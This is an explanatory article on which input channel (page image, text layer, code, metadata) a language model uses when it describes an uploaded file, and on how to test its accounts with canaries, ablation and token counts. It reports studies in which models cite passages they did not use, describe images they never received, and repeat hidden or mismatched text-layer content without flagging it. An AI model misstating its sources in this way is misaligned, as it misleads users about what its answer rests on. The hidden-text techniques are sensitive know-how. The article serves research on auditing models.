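# Whether a model's description of a file shows which input channel it used

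## How a file reaches a model, and what a description can show

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are small units of text or image encoded as numbers, and produces text in reply. When someone uploads a file, such as a report, spreadsheet or photograph, software called the ingestion stack processes it and passes the result to the model, which does not open the file itself. The ingestion stack determines which parts of the file to render as images, which to extract as text and which to drop.

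A vision-language model (VLM) accepts both images and text, so a page can reach it through either of two input channels, as a picture or as text extracted from the file, or through both. Users rarely see which channels their file went through, and many will judge by the model's wording. An answer that opens with "I can see in the image" suggests that the model received an image. How strong this evidence is depends on how often the model would use such wording without the image, and on what exactly the user wants to know.

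### From file to tokens

An analyst might have a quarterly report in Word, with a revenue chart pasted in as a picture. The analyst exports it as a PDF and sends it to an OpenAI model through the company's developer API. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, the API extracts the text and page images and passes both to any model with vision. If the analyst sends the Word file instead, the API extracts only the text, so the chart never reaches the model. For a spreadsheet with the same figures, the API parses at most the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a model-generated summary, so the answer is based partly on that summary.

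Other companies' rules are similar but not identical. According to Google's *Document understanding*, Gemini models receive PDF pages as images and, from Gemini 3 on, the embedded text as well, while every other document type arrives as plain text without its charts or formatting. The path can also vary within one product. ChatGPT analyses both text and images in a PDF attached to a chat, but OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* warns that a file saved to a project may lose its embedded images. ChatGPT could therefore answer the analyst's question about the chart in a chat but fail to answer it in a project, with the same model and file. Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude* states that Claude processes only the text of a PDF longer than 100 pages.

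These arrangements also change over time. OpenAI told users in an older help text that, outside the Enterprise plan, ChatGPT extracted the digital text from a file and discarded any images. A model trained on pages about ChatGPT from that period could give a fluent but outdated description of how it receives files.

In some systems, the model opens the file itself with tools. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) reports that coding agents write and run scripts that call document-parsing libraries, whereas chat assistants send uploads through proprietary pipelines whose extraction step is not public. Li also finds that text extraction dominates in practice because it costs roughly a hundredth as much as rendering a document and having a VLM read the images. Whoever writes the extractor has to decide which parts of the file to read, whether to apply display rules such as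 number formats, and how to order text that the page arranges in two dimensions. Any of these decisions can make what the model receives differ from what a person sees.

Every path turns the file into a sequence of tokens. A text token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. For images, the software cuts the picture into small squares. Anthropic's *Vision* gives their size as 28 by 28 pixels and the number of tokens as ⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels becomes 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens.

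Large images are scaled down before they reach the model. OpenAI's *Images and vision* gives the example of a 1,800 by 2,400 pixel image, about the shape of a scanned page, for models that divide images into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and accept at most 1,536 squares. The full image would need 57 × 75 = 4,275 squares, so the API reduces it to 1,056 by 1,408 pixels, which needs 33 × 44 = 1,452. The smaller image has about a third as many pixels as the original. A footnote that the analyst reads easily on screen may be illegible in it, while the extracted text still contains the exact wording. The API also has a "low" setting, which gives the model a 512 by 512 pixel version, and a newer copy of OpenAI's file guide extends the choice of detail to the page images of PDFs.

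The model receives only this sequence of tokens, so it cannot check the original file for a chart that the extractor dropped. A dropped chart leaves no trace in the tokens unless a caption or a phrase such as "see the chart below" survives. A model with tools can request more, but it receives only what the tool returns.

### The channels, and a source that is not one

The table lists the channels that matter for files, each with a detail from the invented report that only this channel might carry.

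| Channel | What reaches the model | A detail that might come only this way |
|---|---|---|
| Page pixels | An image of the page | The colour of the bars in the revenue chart |
| Extracted text | Characters that software copied from the file | A sentence in white type on a white background |
| Source code | The markup or formulas behind the display | The formula behind a total |
| Metadata | Data about the file | The name in the author field |
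| Tool output | Whatever a program returned to the model | A word count that a script computed |
| Conversation | The user's messages and the model's earlier replies | A remark that the board was pleased |

The input channels overlap because tool output can carry any of the others. For example, Anthropic's image limits also cover screenshots that a tool returns, so pixels sometimes arrive as tool output. A file may also contain metadata that does not reach the model. Anthropic says Claude receives no metadata from images, while OpenAI says ChatGPT can find an uploaded document's author or creation date.

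A description may also include a fact that came through no input channel, because the model learned it in training or guessed it. If the quarterly report came from a famous company, its revenue could appear several times in the training data. Even for an unknown company, "the chart shows revenue rising" is a reasonable guess, because companies choose which charts to put in their quarterly reports. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the same problem in systems that fetch and cite documents, where the model may answer from its parametric memory, meaning what training has stored in its weights, and then add a plausible citation that had no part in producing the answer.

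*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how hard it is to tell where a model's answer came from. In its example, a user asks a model for the capital of Germany and provides a document which states that the capital is Berlin. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the document. The output is the same whether the model took the answer from the document or produced it from its training and then searched for a document that agreed.

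### Delivery, origin and reliance

The question "Did the model use the image?" combines several questions that can have different answers. Delivery concerns which channels reached the model, origin concerns where a particular fact came from, and reliance concerns which input the answer depended on.

Suppose the analyst uploads the PDF with the message "The board is very pleased. Was this a good quarter?", and the model replies that it was a good quarter, with revenue up 14%. The stack passed page images, extracted text and the analyst's message to the model. The 14% figure appears only in the chart, which is an image, and can't be worked out from the extracted text. Unless the model made a lucky guess, it got the figure from the page images.

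The analyst now repeats the question, leaving out one part of the input each time. Without the page images, the model still calls the quarter good but gives no figure. Without the extracted text, it also calls the quarter good. With the whole report but without the remark about the board, it calls the quarter mixed. So the page images reached the model and supplied the only number in its answer, but the verdict depended on the conversation.

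Wallat and colleagues define a citation as faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. The retrieval requirement corresponds to delivery, and the causal requirement corresponds to reliance. Support is weaker than origin because a document can contain a fact that the model took from somewhere else, as in the Berlin example.

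### What the model says and what it gives away

A stated source is what the model says about where its information came from, such as "I can see in the image", "according to the file's properties", or a citation in brackets. Telltale content is a detail in the answer that was present in only one channel, which shows that the model used that channel. If the model mentions the orange bars of the revenue chart, and no text in the file names the colour, the orange bars are telltale content even if the model doesn't say it is looking at a picture.

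A model can misstate its source in a way that is easy to miss. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, questions with five retrieved passages each and asked it to cite one passage per sentence. They then copied four words of the model's answer into a passage it had not cited and ran the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the article on Ledger was still among the passages.

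This happened for 14.0% and 14.8% of cited sentences on two Wikipedia-based question sets, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model, with rewards for correct final answers, did it at broadly similar rates, so there is no sign here that rewarding correct answers improves citations.

Wallat and colleagues, who devised the test, had put the share of unfaithful citations as high as 57%. That figure needs some caution because, as Khan and Bhuyan point out, the earlier study reported raw rates without a matching run that left out the planted words. In one variant of Khan and Bhuyan's own test, the raw rate was between 79% and 90%, but the model also cited the passage in every run without the planted words, because the test had picked passages that the answer already cited elsewhere. Their lower figures come from the variant where this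 cannot happen. Even so, the test shows only that a model will cite a passage because of a superficial match of words. It does not directly measure which passage the answer came from, and it concerns 7B models choosing between passages of text, which is not quite the same as naming an input channel.

A detail available through only one channel can show which channel a model used, without relying on the model's description of itself. In Li's example, a spreadsheet cell stores 1,000,000, but its number format makes Excel display $1,000. A model that reports a budget of a million evidently had access to the stored value. Researchers can also plant a canary, a unique, meaningless string, in one channel. If the string appears in the model's output, the model has read that channel.

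A telltale detail identifies a channel only if it is absent from every other channel and too specific to guess, so a random string of twelve characters is a better test than "orange". A description that omits the detail shows little, because a model can receive a page and leave most of it unmentioned. A detail that does appear can help show what reached the model and through which channel, but not whether the model relied on it. The 14% in the analyst's answer came from the chart, but the verdict was the same without the chart.

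### How much an account is worth

Statisticians measure the weight of a piece of evidence by a likelihood ratio. For a model's account of its input, this is

P(account | channel used) / P(account | channel not used),

that is, how often the model gives this account when it used the channel, divided by how often it gives the same account when it did not. A ratio of 1 means that the account is worthless as evidence, however sincere it sounds. To update a belief, one multiplies the prior odds by the ratio.

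Suppose "used" means "delivered", and a model writes "I can see the image" in 98% of runs with the image and 60% of runs without it (these numbers are invented). The ratio is 0.98 / 0.60 = 1.63, so someone who started at even odds that the image had arrived should, after reading the statement, hold odds of 1.63 to 1, or a probability of 62%. The statement raises the probability by only 12 points, even though the model was right in nearly every run where it had the image.

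A model's description is weak evidence that it received an image if it often gives such descriptions without one, and there is good reason not to assume that this is rare. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) notes from earlier work that models sometimes describe images that nobody supplied, an error known as a mirage. Measuring how often this happens requires runs in which the experimenter knows that the image channel was closed. A test that always supplies the image can show that the model is 98% accurate, but it can't measure how strongly the model's statement indicates that the channel was open.

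With the same invented numbers, the statement's absence is much more informative than its presence. The model omits it in 2% of runs with the image and 40% of runs without the image, a ratio of 0.05, so an omission lowers a 50% probability that the model received the image to about 5%. Telltale content is more informative when it appears. If a canary appears in half of the runs where its channel was open and in one in 100,000 of the runs where it was closed, the ratio is 50,000, and a single appearance makes it almost certain that the channel delivered the file.

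Prior knowledge often matters more than the model's account. If a product's documentation makes it 95% likely that page images reach the model, the model's claim to see the image raises this to 97%. Asking again doesn't help much. Three repetitions of "I can see the image" would give a combined likelihood ratio of more than 4 only if they were independent, but a model that makes the claim by habit will repeat it.

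The ratio also has to be measured for the question being asked. A statement may be good evidence that an image arrived but no evidence that the answer depended on it, so a ratio measured for delivery can't be assumed to apply to origin or reliance.

### Checking an account against behaviour

Showing that a model relied on an input requires an experiment. Ablation means removing one input and running the model again to see whether its answer changes. The analyst did this with the page images, the text and the remark about the board. Since a model can give different answers to the same prompt by chance, a single changed answer proves little unless the experimenter repeats the runs or removes the randomness. Javadov and colleagues removed the randomness by having the model pick its most probable token at every step.

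Their study also provides a way to grade a model's claims about itself. They ask the model to predict, for example, that the text alone would have led to the same answer, or that a missing image would change nothing. They then run the model on exactly those inputs and compare the result with the claim. Behavioural faithfulness is the agreement between the model's stated dependence on an input and what happens when the experimenter removes or restores that input, whether or not the answer is correct. If the analyst's model claimed to have judged the quarter by the chart, the claim would fail, because the verdict was the same without the chart.

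Passing such a test does not show how the model computed its answer, and Javadov and colleagues expressly make no claim about internal computation. Suppose the 14% appeared in both the text and the chart. Removing the chart would leave the answer unchanged if the model had read the number from the text, or if it had read the number from the chart and used the text only once the chart was gone. An account that named the text as sufficient would match the model's behaviour in both cases. A model could even pass without any access to its own workings, by naming the text every time, if the text happened to be enough for every document in the test.

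## PDFs: the page image and the text layer

A model may receive a PDF as both page images and extracted text. The images show the page as a person would see it. The extracted text comes from the text layer, the characters that software can recover from the file, which the format stores separately from the drawn page. The two usually agree, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model read. When they differ, the answer can show which one it used, regardless of what the model says about its source.

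### Why the page and its text can differ

A PDF page is a list of drawing instructions. Each text instruction gives a font, a position and some character codes, and the font supplies a drawing, or glyph, for each code. A viewer can display the page without any record of which letter a glyph represents.

*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) explains where an extractor looks for that record. It first checks the font for a table that maps codes to Unicode, the standard numbering of characters. If there is no table, the extractor tries to infer the character from the glyph's name, and if that fails, it treats the code itself as the character. The PDF standard does not require the table to match the drawings. The table exists so that people can search and copy text in fonts with unusual encodings, and a viewer that ignores it will still draw the page correctly.

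A PDF can also attach replacement text to part of a page to help with accessibility and copy-and-paste. Some extractors return the replacement text, and others return the original characters.

Extracted text can also come out in the wrong order. Every instruction has its own coordinates, so software can write the instructions in any sequence without changing how the page looks. *pdfPapers* (2021) notes that even a single paragraph may consist of several parts drawn in any order. Suppose a page has two columns and three rows, which a person reads across as A B C D E F. If the file draws the left column first, an extractor that follows the file's order returns A C E B D F. If the left column held labels and the right column held numbers, the extracted text would list all the labels and then all the numbers, and the model would have to work out which belongs to which.

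Extraction can fail without any bad intent. *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025) lists everyday causes, including custom fonts, missing Unicode support in older files, and scans that contain no text. The problem can be common in some kinds of document. Of the 150 clinical trial protocols that Lin, Low and colleagues collected from a public registry for *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (2026), 16 had no text layer. Depending on the task, the text layer lacked or garbled something the task needed in up to 31.5% of files, and a reader had to go to the drawn page for those.

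A garbled text layer is harder to notice than a missing one, because the extractor can still return neat rows of wrong characters. Lin and colleagues instructed their agent to read every character from the page image when the text layer is unusable, though it may still take a table's grid from the text layer. Liu and Ming checked 4,722 academic papers and found that 6.81% had fonts without reliable character data, compared with 0.24% of 5,000 PDFs from the web. They inspected 30 of the flagged papers by hand and found all of them harmless, mostly products of the typesetting system TeX. The extractor has to guess the characters in a flagged paper, but it may well guess correctly.

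Accidents like these can reveal which channel a model used. Suppose a page shows "Version 4.2" and its broken text layer reads "Version 8.6". A model that reports 8.6 took the number from the text layer, and a model that reports 4.2 almost certainly took it from the page image. Ordinary words are less useful because a language model that receives "trea?ment" can restore the missing letter from context. Version numbers, doses and reference codes are hard to restore that way.

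### Twenty-five mismatches in seven services

Liu and Ming looked for such differences systematically. They used a language model to propose places where drawing and extraction might diverge, based on a machine-readable description of the PDF standard. They then tested the proposals by running generated files through several open-source PDF engines. Of 532 groups of test files, 72 produced different extracted text in different engines. Many of these had the same cause, and they reduced the 72 to 25 distinct mismatches. In each mismatch, the visible page is stable but the extracted text differs from it.

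| Family | Mismatches | What the page shows | What an extractor may return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced text | 3 | Ordinary text | The characters declared in the font's table or as replacement text |
| Hidden text | 11 | Nothing at that place | Text that the file contains but a viewer does not show |
| Reading order | 3 | Words in one order | The same words in another order |
| Font decoding | 8 | Ordinary text | The extractor's guess when font data are incomplete |

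They ran the 25 files through 16 PDF processing stacks, ten of which both draw pages and extract text. Every stack exposed some of the mismatches. Among the ten, Adobe Acrobat had the fewest, with extracted text that differed from the page it drew in 9 cases, compared with 22 for the open-source library Pdfium.

The researchers then tested seven commercial services, using the models available through official APIs from March 2026: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.2, GLM-5.1, Qwen-Long and Kimi K2.6. They built each mismatch into a one-page document and asked the model either to summarise it or to answer a short question about it. In one document, the page shows the review code LARK-27, while the extracted text reads LARK-27XQ9. If the model answers with the longer code, it must have received the text layer.

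Every service exposed at least 12 of the 25 mismatches. Gemini 3 exposed the fewest and GPT-5.4 the most, with 21. A mismatch counted as exposed if the text-layer version appeared in at least one of ten calls, but few results depended on this low threshold. The text-layer version appeared at least once for 169 combinations of task, mismatch and service, and for 161 of those it appeared in at least eight of the ten calls.

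Liu and Ming did not ask the models how they had read the file, so the study has no answers to that question to check. They counted a summary only when the model presented the text-layer claim as part of the document, and they excluded answers that only warned about hidden text. In the cases they counted, the model's description of the document was accurate for the text layer but false for the page the user had open.

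A mismatch that does not show up is harder to interpret. The service may discard the text layer, clean it up before passing it on, or supply it with a page image that the model relies on instead. Gemini 3's output revealed 10 of the 11 hidden-text mismatches but none of the font-decoding ones. It was clearly receiving text from the text layer, though a test using only font-decoding mismatches would have suggested otherwise.

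### One model behind several pipelines

Exposure depended more on the software around the model than on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ considerably in ability, but they exposed the same 15 mismatches through Anthropic's API. GPT-5.4 exposed 21 mismatches through OpenAI's API but only 17 through Microsoft's Azure cloud, which seems to filter out some text that is off the page or too small to see.

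Mismatch counts in web chat again differed from those through the API. Sonnet 4.6 rose from 15 to 19, and GPT-5.4 fell from 21 to 19. Gemini 3 changed the most, falling from 12 to none, as would be expected if Gemini's web product gave the model page images without the text layer.

Liu and Ming tested whether this held for longer files by adding harmless filler pages before the test page. At 40 and 80 pages, Gemini's web chat still exposed none of the mismatches. At 120 pages it exposed 21 of the 25, including all the replaced and hidden text. The product had apparently switched from page images to extracted text somewhere between 80 and 120 pages, possibly to save money, without telling the user. This is an inference, because Liu and Ming could observe only the answers, but Anthropic documents a similar 100-page limit for uploads to Claude.

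This makes it hard for a model to describe its input correctly from general knowledge of the product. "I read your PDF as page images" could be right for an 80-page file and wrong for a 120-page file with the same model on the same website. To get both right, the model would have to notice a difference in the tokens it received. Nobody in this study asked Gemini how it had read the files on either side of the switch, though the comparison would have been informative.

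### How strong the evidence from a canary is

The longer review code, LARK-27XQ9, works as a canary for the text layer. Its value depends on how rarely models produce it when it isn't in the text layer. To measure this, Liu and Ming ran matched controls, removing the mismatch from every document but keeping the visible page and the prompt. They tested 36 combinations of document and task on seven services, five times each. No model produced the claim or answer that had been in the text layer in any of the 1,260 runs.

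The true false-positive rate can be above zero even when a sample contains no false positives. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no false positives in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper confidence bound of approximately 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. For 1,260 runs, the bound is about 0.24%.

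The independence assumption is doubtful here because five calls with the same file, prompt and service are nearly repeats of one trial. Counting each combination of document, task and service only once gives 36 × 7 = 252 trials and a bound of 1.2%, five times as high.

Even so, the likelihood ratio is large. If the text-layer version appears in 80% of runs in which the text layer reached the model, the ratio is 333 with a false-positive rate of 0.24% and 67 with a rate of 1.2%. The 80% is generous because it reflects combinations that had already succeeded at least once. If the text-layer version appeared in only 10% of those runs, the ratio would be 42 under the 0.24% bound and about 8 under the 1.2% bound.

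The controls rule out that the model guessed or invented the claim, but not that it saw the claim on the page. The paper therefore also reports rendering every document in ten PDF programs and checking by eye that the claim was invisible in all of them.

A random canary is more reliable than these measurements suggest. There are about 2.8 trillion strings of eight capital letters and digits, so a model has practically no chance of guessing one, and control runs aren't needed to establish this. The string could still leak, for example if it also appears in the file name or in an earlier message. The bound of 0.24% matters more for meaningful claims that a model might conceivably make up, such as an allegation about a library's renovation in one of the test documents.

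### Identifying the hidden parser

Extractors also return different text from the same file, and this can reveal which one a service uses. Liu and Ming made one file from four of their test pages, which covered the character table, reading order and two kinds of incomplete font data. Each of the 16 processing stacks returned a different set of strings.

They repeated the exercise with seven PDF loaders in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications on language models, and report finding two pages that are enough to tell all seven apart.

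| Loader | First page, which shows LARK-27 | Second page, which shows ABC |
|---|---|---|
| PyPDF | LARK-27XQ9 | The names of the three glyphs |
| PyMuPDF | LARK-27XQ9 | CAB |
| PyPDFium2 | LARK-27XQ9 | ABC |
| PDFMiner | LARK-27XQ9 | ABC |
| Docling | XQ9LARK-27 | The names of the three glyphs |
| OpenDataLoader | LARK-27 | Nothing |
| Unstructured | LARK-27X | ABC |

PyPDFium2 and PDFMiner have identical entries in this table. If the two pages do separate them, as Liu and Ming report, the difference must be in a detail the table omits, perhaps spacing. The other five loaders each have a distinct pair of outputs.

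Perfect separation in a known panel is also limited evidence, because Liu and Ming searched for pages that would distinguish these particular loaders. They did not measure how often the method would name the wrong parser for a service whose software is unknown. Such a service may run a customised version, fall back on optical character recognition (OCR, software that reads text from an image) or tidy the text before the model receives it. For commercial products, they therefore treat a signature only as evidence about the type of parser. Qwen-Long, for instance, exposed all three reading-order mismatches, which suggests an extractor that follows the file's own order.

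To check whether a model's claim "I can see the page" is true, an auditor usually needs to know only whether the model received the page image, the text layer, or both. The version of the PDF library makes little difference.

### When the model receives both

Some services supply both views. According to Anthropic's *PDF support*, the Claude API converts each page into an image and provides it alongside the page's extracted text. "I can see the page" is then true of every PDF processed this way, so it doesn't show whether a particular fact came from the image or the text.

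Liu and Ming's results for Claude illustrate the difference between what a model receives and where the details in its answer come from. If the documentation describes the runs correctly, Sonnet 4.6 had an image of the visible page each time, but it gave the text-layer version for 15 of the 25 mismatches. In those cases, it could have truthfully said that it could see the page, even though the disputed detail in its answer came from the text layer.

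*Found but Not Read* (2026) gives reason to doubt that a model with a good page image relies mainly on that image, at least for smaller models. Xia, Cheng and colleagues wrote 2,346 questions about 1,173 ordinary documents and gave a VLM 16 page images for each question, which almost always included the pages with the answer. They then repeated the questions with the same images plus text that OCR software had read from them. The added text raised accuracy by 13 to 16 percentage points, although it contained nothing that was not already on the pages.

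The exact text layer helped about twice as much as OCR. On questions with a single piece of evidence, the main model, Qwen3-VL-2B, answered 35.0% correctly from images alone, 50.6% with OCR text and 69.1% with the text layer. So at least 49% of its correct answers with the text layer were to questions it had got wrong from the images alone, even though it had the page in view.

The model's main difficulty was finding the passage among 16 dense pages. When the researchers cut out the relevant blocks and appended them as separate images, they recovered 87% to 92% of the benefit of OCR text. Drawing red boxes around the same blocks on the full pages recovered none of it.

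On a second set of documents, extracted text improved accuracy by 8.5 points where the evidence was text but reduced it by 4.6 points where the evidence was a chart or figure. For a PDF that arrives both ways, it is therefore sensible to start by assuming that wording probably came from the text layer and the shape of a curve from the image. This assumption is weaker for the leading commercial models, which Xia and colleagues did not test. They found a gain from the text layer in all six open models they tried, which came from three families. Within the Qwen3-VL family, however, the gain on single-evidence questions shrank as the models grew, from 36 points at 2 billion parameters to 23 points at 8 billion.

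### Token counts and tool logs

A developer who calls a model through an API can check whether it received page images without relying on its description of the file. The API response reports how many input tokens the service processed, and page images use many tokens, so the count should be noticeably lower without them.

Amazon sells access to Claude and other models through its cloud service Amazon Bedrock, which has two interfaces, InvokeModel and Converse. AWS's *Citations API and PDF support for Claude models now in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) advertised the analysis of charts and visual content through both. According to a May 2026 version of Anthropic's *PDF support*, however, Converse passed Claude only the extracted text unless the developer switched on citations, a feature that links statements in the answer to passages in the document. Anthropic estimated that a three-page PDF used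 about 1,000 tokens in the text-only mode and about 7,000 with page images.

The difference is about 2,000 tokens per page. By Anthropic's formula for image tokens, a picture of roughly 1,092 by 1,428 pixels would use that many (39 × 51 = 1,989 squares), and that is a plausible size for a page. If Claude claimed to see a chart in a three-page file that had used 1,000 tokens, the developer could reject the claim from the token count alone.

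The total token count is less reliable without a baseline. Anthropic estimates that a page typically contains 1,500 to 3,000 tokens of text, so three full pages could use 4,500 to 9,000 tokens with no images. A count of 7,000 could come from a sparse document with images or a dense one without them. The developer can find out which by extracting the text, counting its tokens separately and checking whether the request used substantially more.

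Anthropic's current PDF guide no longer describes the text-only mode, and Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)* mentions only that both interfaces support PDFs. The mode may have been removed, or it may still exist without being documented. Liu and Ming's test found 15 mismatches for Sonnet 4.6 on Bedrock, the same number as through Anthropic's own API, but this doesn't show whether the mode still exists, because the test detects the text layer, which both modes deliver. A test for missing page images would have to use a detail that exists only in the image, or a token count.

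For coding agents, the log of tool calls plays a similar role. Lin and colleagues used such logs to check whether agents had looked at the page, or run OCR on it, when the text layer was inadequate. In the task of extracting a trial's objectives and endpoints, 28 files had inadequate text layers. GPT-6 Astra looked at the page or ran OCR for all 28, Claude Opus 5 for 19 and the open model Qwen3.8-27B for 13. Whether an agent received page images thus varied from file to file, because the agent decided whether to request them.

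A log displayed in a product's interface may be less complete. In one of Liu and Ming's tests, Kimi's web chat showed a trace of the extraction library PyPDF2, but the final answer was inconsistent with that trace. The trace may have shown only part of how the file was processed.

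## Office files and vector graphics: the code and what it displays

A Word, Excel or PowerPoint file is a compressed folder of text files, mostly in XML, a markup language that wraps content in labelled tags. The main text, styles, comments and footers are in separate files, and other files record how these refer to each other. An Office program uses all of them to work out what to show on the screen. The standard for these files, Office Open XML, is more than 5,000 pages long, and the extractors that prepare files for language models follow only some of its display rules.

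A picture in the SVG format (Scalable Vector Graphics) is also text, a short program that specifies which shapes a browser should draw and where. For both kinds of file, a model may receive the code, an image of what the code displays, or both.

### Stored and displayed values

Li's budget spreadsheet stores a total of 1,000,000 but displays $1,000. The cell's number format, held in a separate part of the package, makes Excel divide the number by a thousand and put a dollar sign in front. People often use such formats to present figures in thousands.

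If a sheet displays a total of 1,000 and the model reports a million, this suggests that the model read the stored value, because a model with only an image of the sheet would have no reason to multiply by a thousand. But if a heading labels the amounts as thousands, the reported total no longer identifies the channel, because a careful reader of the image would make the same conversion.

A reported total of $1,000 is more ambiguous. It could come from an image of the sheet, but it doesn't show that the model saw one. Li also gave a cell of this kind to seven spreadsheet extractors. Six returned 1,000,000, but Apache Tika/POI applied the format and returned $1,000 as text. A coding agent could also read the stored number and the format and do the division itself.

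### Thirty-one places where extraction and display differ

To find other differences, Li tested ten widely used open-source extractors. He placed canaries in the locations of test documents that can hold text, ran the extractors, and compared the canaries in their output with those Office shows in its default view. In 31 locations, at least one extractor returned hidden text or dropped visible text.

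| Format | Locations exposing hidden content | Locations dropping visible content | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | 10 | 1 | Exposes speaker notes, hidden slides and text beyond the slide's edge |
| Word | 4 | 8 | Drops headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes |
| Excel | 5 | 3 | Exposes hidden sheets and rows, drops chart text |

Here, "hidden" means not shown in the default view. Speaker notes count as hidden because a slide show leaves them out, although the presenter can open them.

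The exposed locations also include alternative text, a description that authors add to a picture for people who use screen readers. Suppose a slide contains a photograph with the alternative text "Workers repairing a bridge". A model that received only the extracted text could mention the workers and the bridge, and its answer would look like evidence that it had received the photograph.

Extractors can also change the order of visible text. On a slide with four text boxes that a person reads as A B C D, one of the five PowerPoint extractors kept that order, two returned C A D B, and two returned B A D C.

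Li then checked how often these features occur in 2,229 real files from a collection of government documents and national open-data portals. Speaker notes appeared in 71% of the presentations and footers in 56% of the Word documents. Hidden text appeared in 7% of the Word documents, and 7% of the spreadsheets had a number format that materially changed a value. The rates may differ in private business files.

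For presentations, a user can therefore often check for text extraction without planting a marker in the file. If a summary includes a detail that appears only in the speaker notes, the model received text from the file. In spreadsheets, stored and displayed values differ enough for the reported figure to help identify the channel in only about one file in fourteen.

### How often the reply mentioned a difference

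Li built test documents around five differences. One had a false security certification in hidden text, and another had a safety limit in a footer that some extractors drop. A third used a number format like the one in the budget. In the fourth, some extractors return the text boxes in an order that swaps the parties to a contract clause. In the fifth, a hidden prefix turns "authorized" into "unauthorized". None of the documents contained instructions to the model.

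He tested four chat assistants and four coding agents in October 2026, running ten trials of each document on each system. He asked the chat assistants to summarise the file and gave the agents a task suited to the document, such as finding the total due on an invoice. The table shows the number of trials, out of ten, in which the document misled each system.

| System | Hidden claim | Dropped limit | Number format | Text-box order | Hidden prefix |
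|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| ChatGPT | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude | 10 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Copilot CLI | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Codex | 10 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 10 |
| Claude Code | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Antigravity | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A trial counted as misled only if the reply adopted the altered reading and mentioned no discrepancy. This happened in 64% of the 400 trials. The rate was 75% for the chat assistants and just over half for the agents.

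The remaining trials include replies that simply matched the visible document, and Li does not separate these from replies that flagged a discrepancy. So ChatGPT's zero for the hidden claim could mean that the model noticed the hidden text or that the text never reached it.

In 70 of the 80 number-format trials, the reply gave the stored figure without comment. At most ten replies (12.5%) therefore mentioned, unprompted, that the stored and displayed values differed. Nine of those ten came from Antigravity, and none of the 40 replies from chat assistants mentioned the difference. The count is approximate because an AI judge scored the chat replies and a text pattern detected the agents' warnings. The percentage might also change with other spreadsheets.

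### Why the models were silent

A model can't report a difference if it received only one of the two values. Li tested this by giving GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 extracted text, with no file or tools. He tested four of the five differences, omitting text-box order. For each, the models received either the output of an ordinary extractor or text from a control document that stated the visible content plainly.

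All three models followed the text they received in every trial. They gave the invoice total as 1,000,000 with the ordinary extraction and as $1,000 with the control. Claude Opus 5.5 also compared the inflated total with the line items and found that they matched, because the extractor had left the line items unscaled too.

This shows that the extracted text was enough to cause the wrong answers. It is a poor test of whether models express doubts unprompted, because the prompt told them to use only the extracted content and to answer concisely. Still, a model that gave longer answers would have had no displayed value to compare with the stored one.

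In the experiment, the stored figure appeared in all 30 answers based on the ordinary extraction and in none of the 30 based on the control. By the rule of three, the true rate for the control is probably below 10%, so the stored figure favors the ordinary extraction as the channel by a likelihood ratio of at least about 10. The real ratio should be much higher, because a model that hasn't received the stored figure is unlikely to produce a number exactly a thousand times too large.

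### When the agent chooses how to read the file

The coding agents could examine the files further. Their tool calls show that Copilot CLI and Codex mostly relied on the text that a standard extraction returned, while Claude Code and Antigravity unpacked the package and inspected its parts. The test documents misled Claude Code and Antigravity far less often.

Antigravity sometimes reported that a cell displayed 1,000 but stored 1,000,000. This is informative telltale content because a model needs both the stored value and either the format or an image to write it. But the word "displayed" doesn't show that Antigravity saw the sheet, since it could have worked out the displayed value from the code. Claude Code also tends to unpack files, but it gave the stored total in all ten trials, presumably because it did not apply the format.

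Products from the same company differed widely. The documents misled Claude's chat assistant in 80% of trials and Claude Code in 24%, and Gemini in 100% and Google's Antigravity in 22%. Li attributes this to how each product reads the file. The tool calls make this plausible, but the chat assistants and the agents also received different prompts, which could explain part of the gap.

The choice of model can still matter when the model decides whether to request another channel. Li imported the same documents into Notion, a document application with a choice of models. Every model began with extracted text. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered from this text alone, and each adopted the altered reading in all 50 trials. Grok-4.6 also had a vision-language model look at the rendered document, and it adopted the altered reading in none of its trials.

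Some systems changed their approach between trials. Claude's chat assistant missed the footer in six of ten trials and read it in the other four, so we can't infer what a product did in a particular run from its usual method, even when the file is the same.

### A picture that is also a program

*Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of models that write code for visual content, describes SVG as a format built from explicit paths, shapes, groups, styles and coordinates. A very small SVG picture might look like this:

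```
<svg viewBox="0 0 100 100">
  <g id="cat">
    <circle cx="50" cy="50" r="40" fill="grey"/>
  </g>
</svg>
```

The code defines a group labelled "cat" that contains a single grey circle. A browser draws the circle and ignores the label, which exists only for programmers and their software.

A model that describes this file as "a cat" has read the code, provided that neither the file name nor the conversation mentions a cat. "A grey circle" could have come from either channel, because the code names the shape and colour and the picture shows them. "A circle with a radius of 40" suggests the code, since a viewer has no natural reason to measure in those units.

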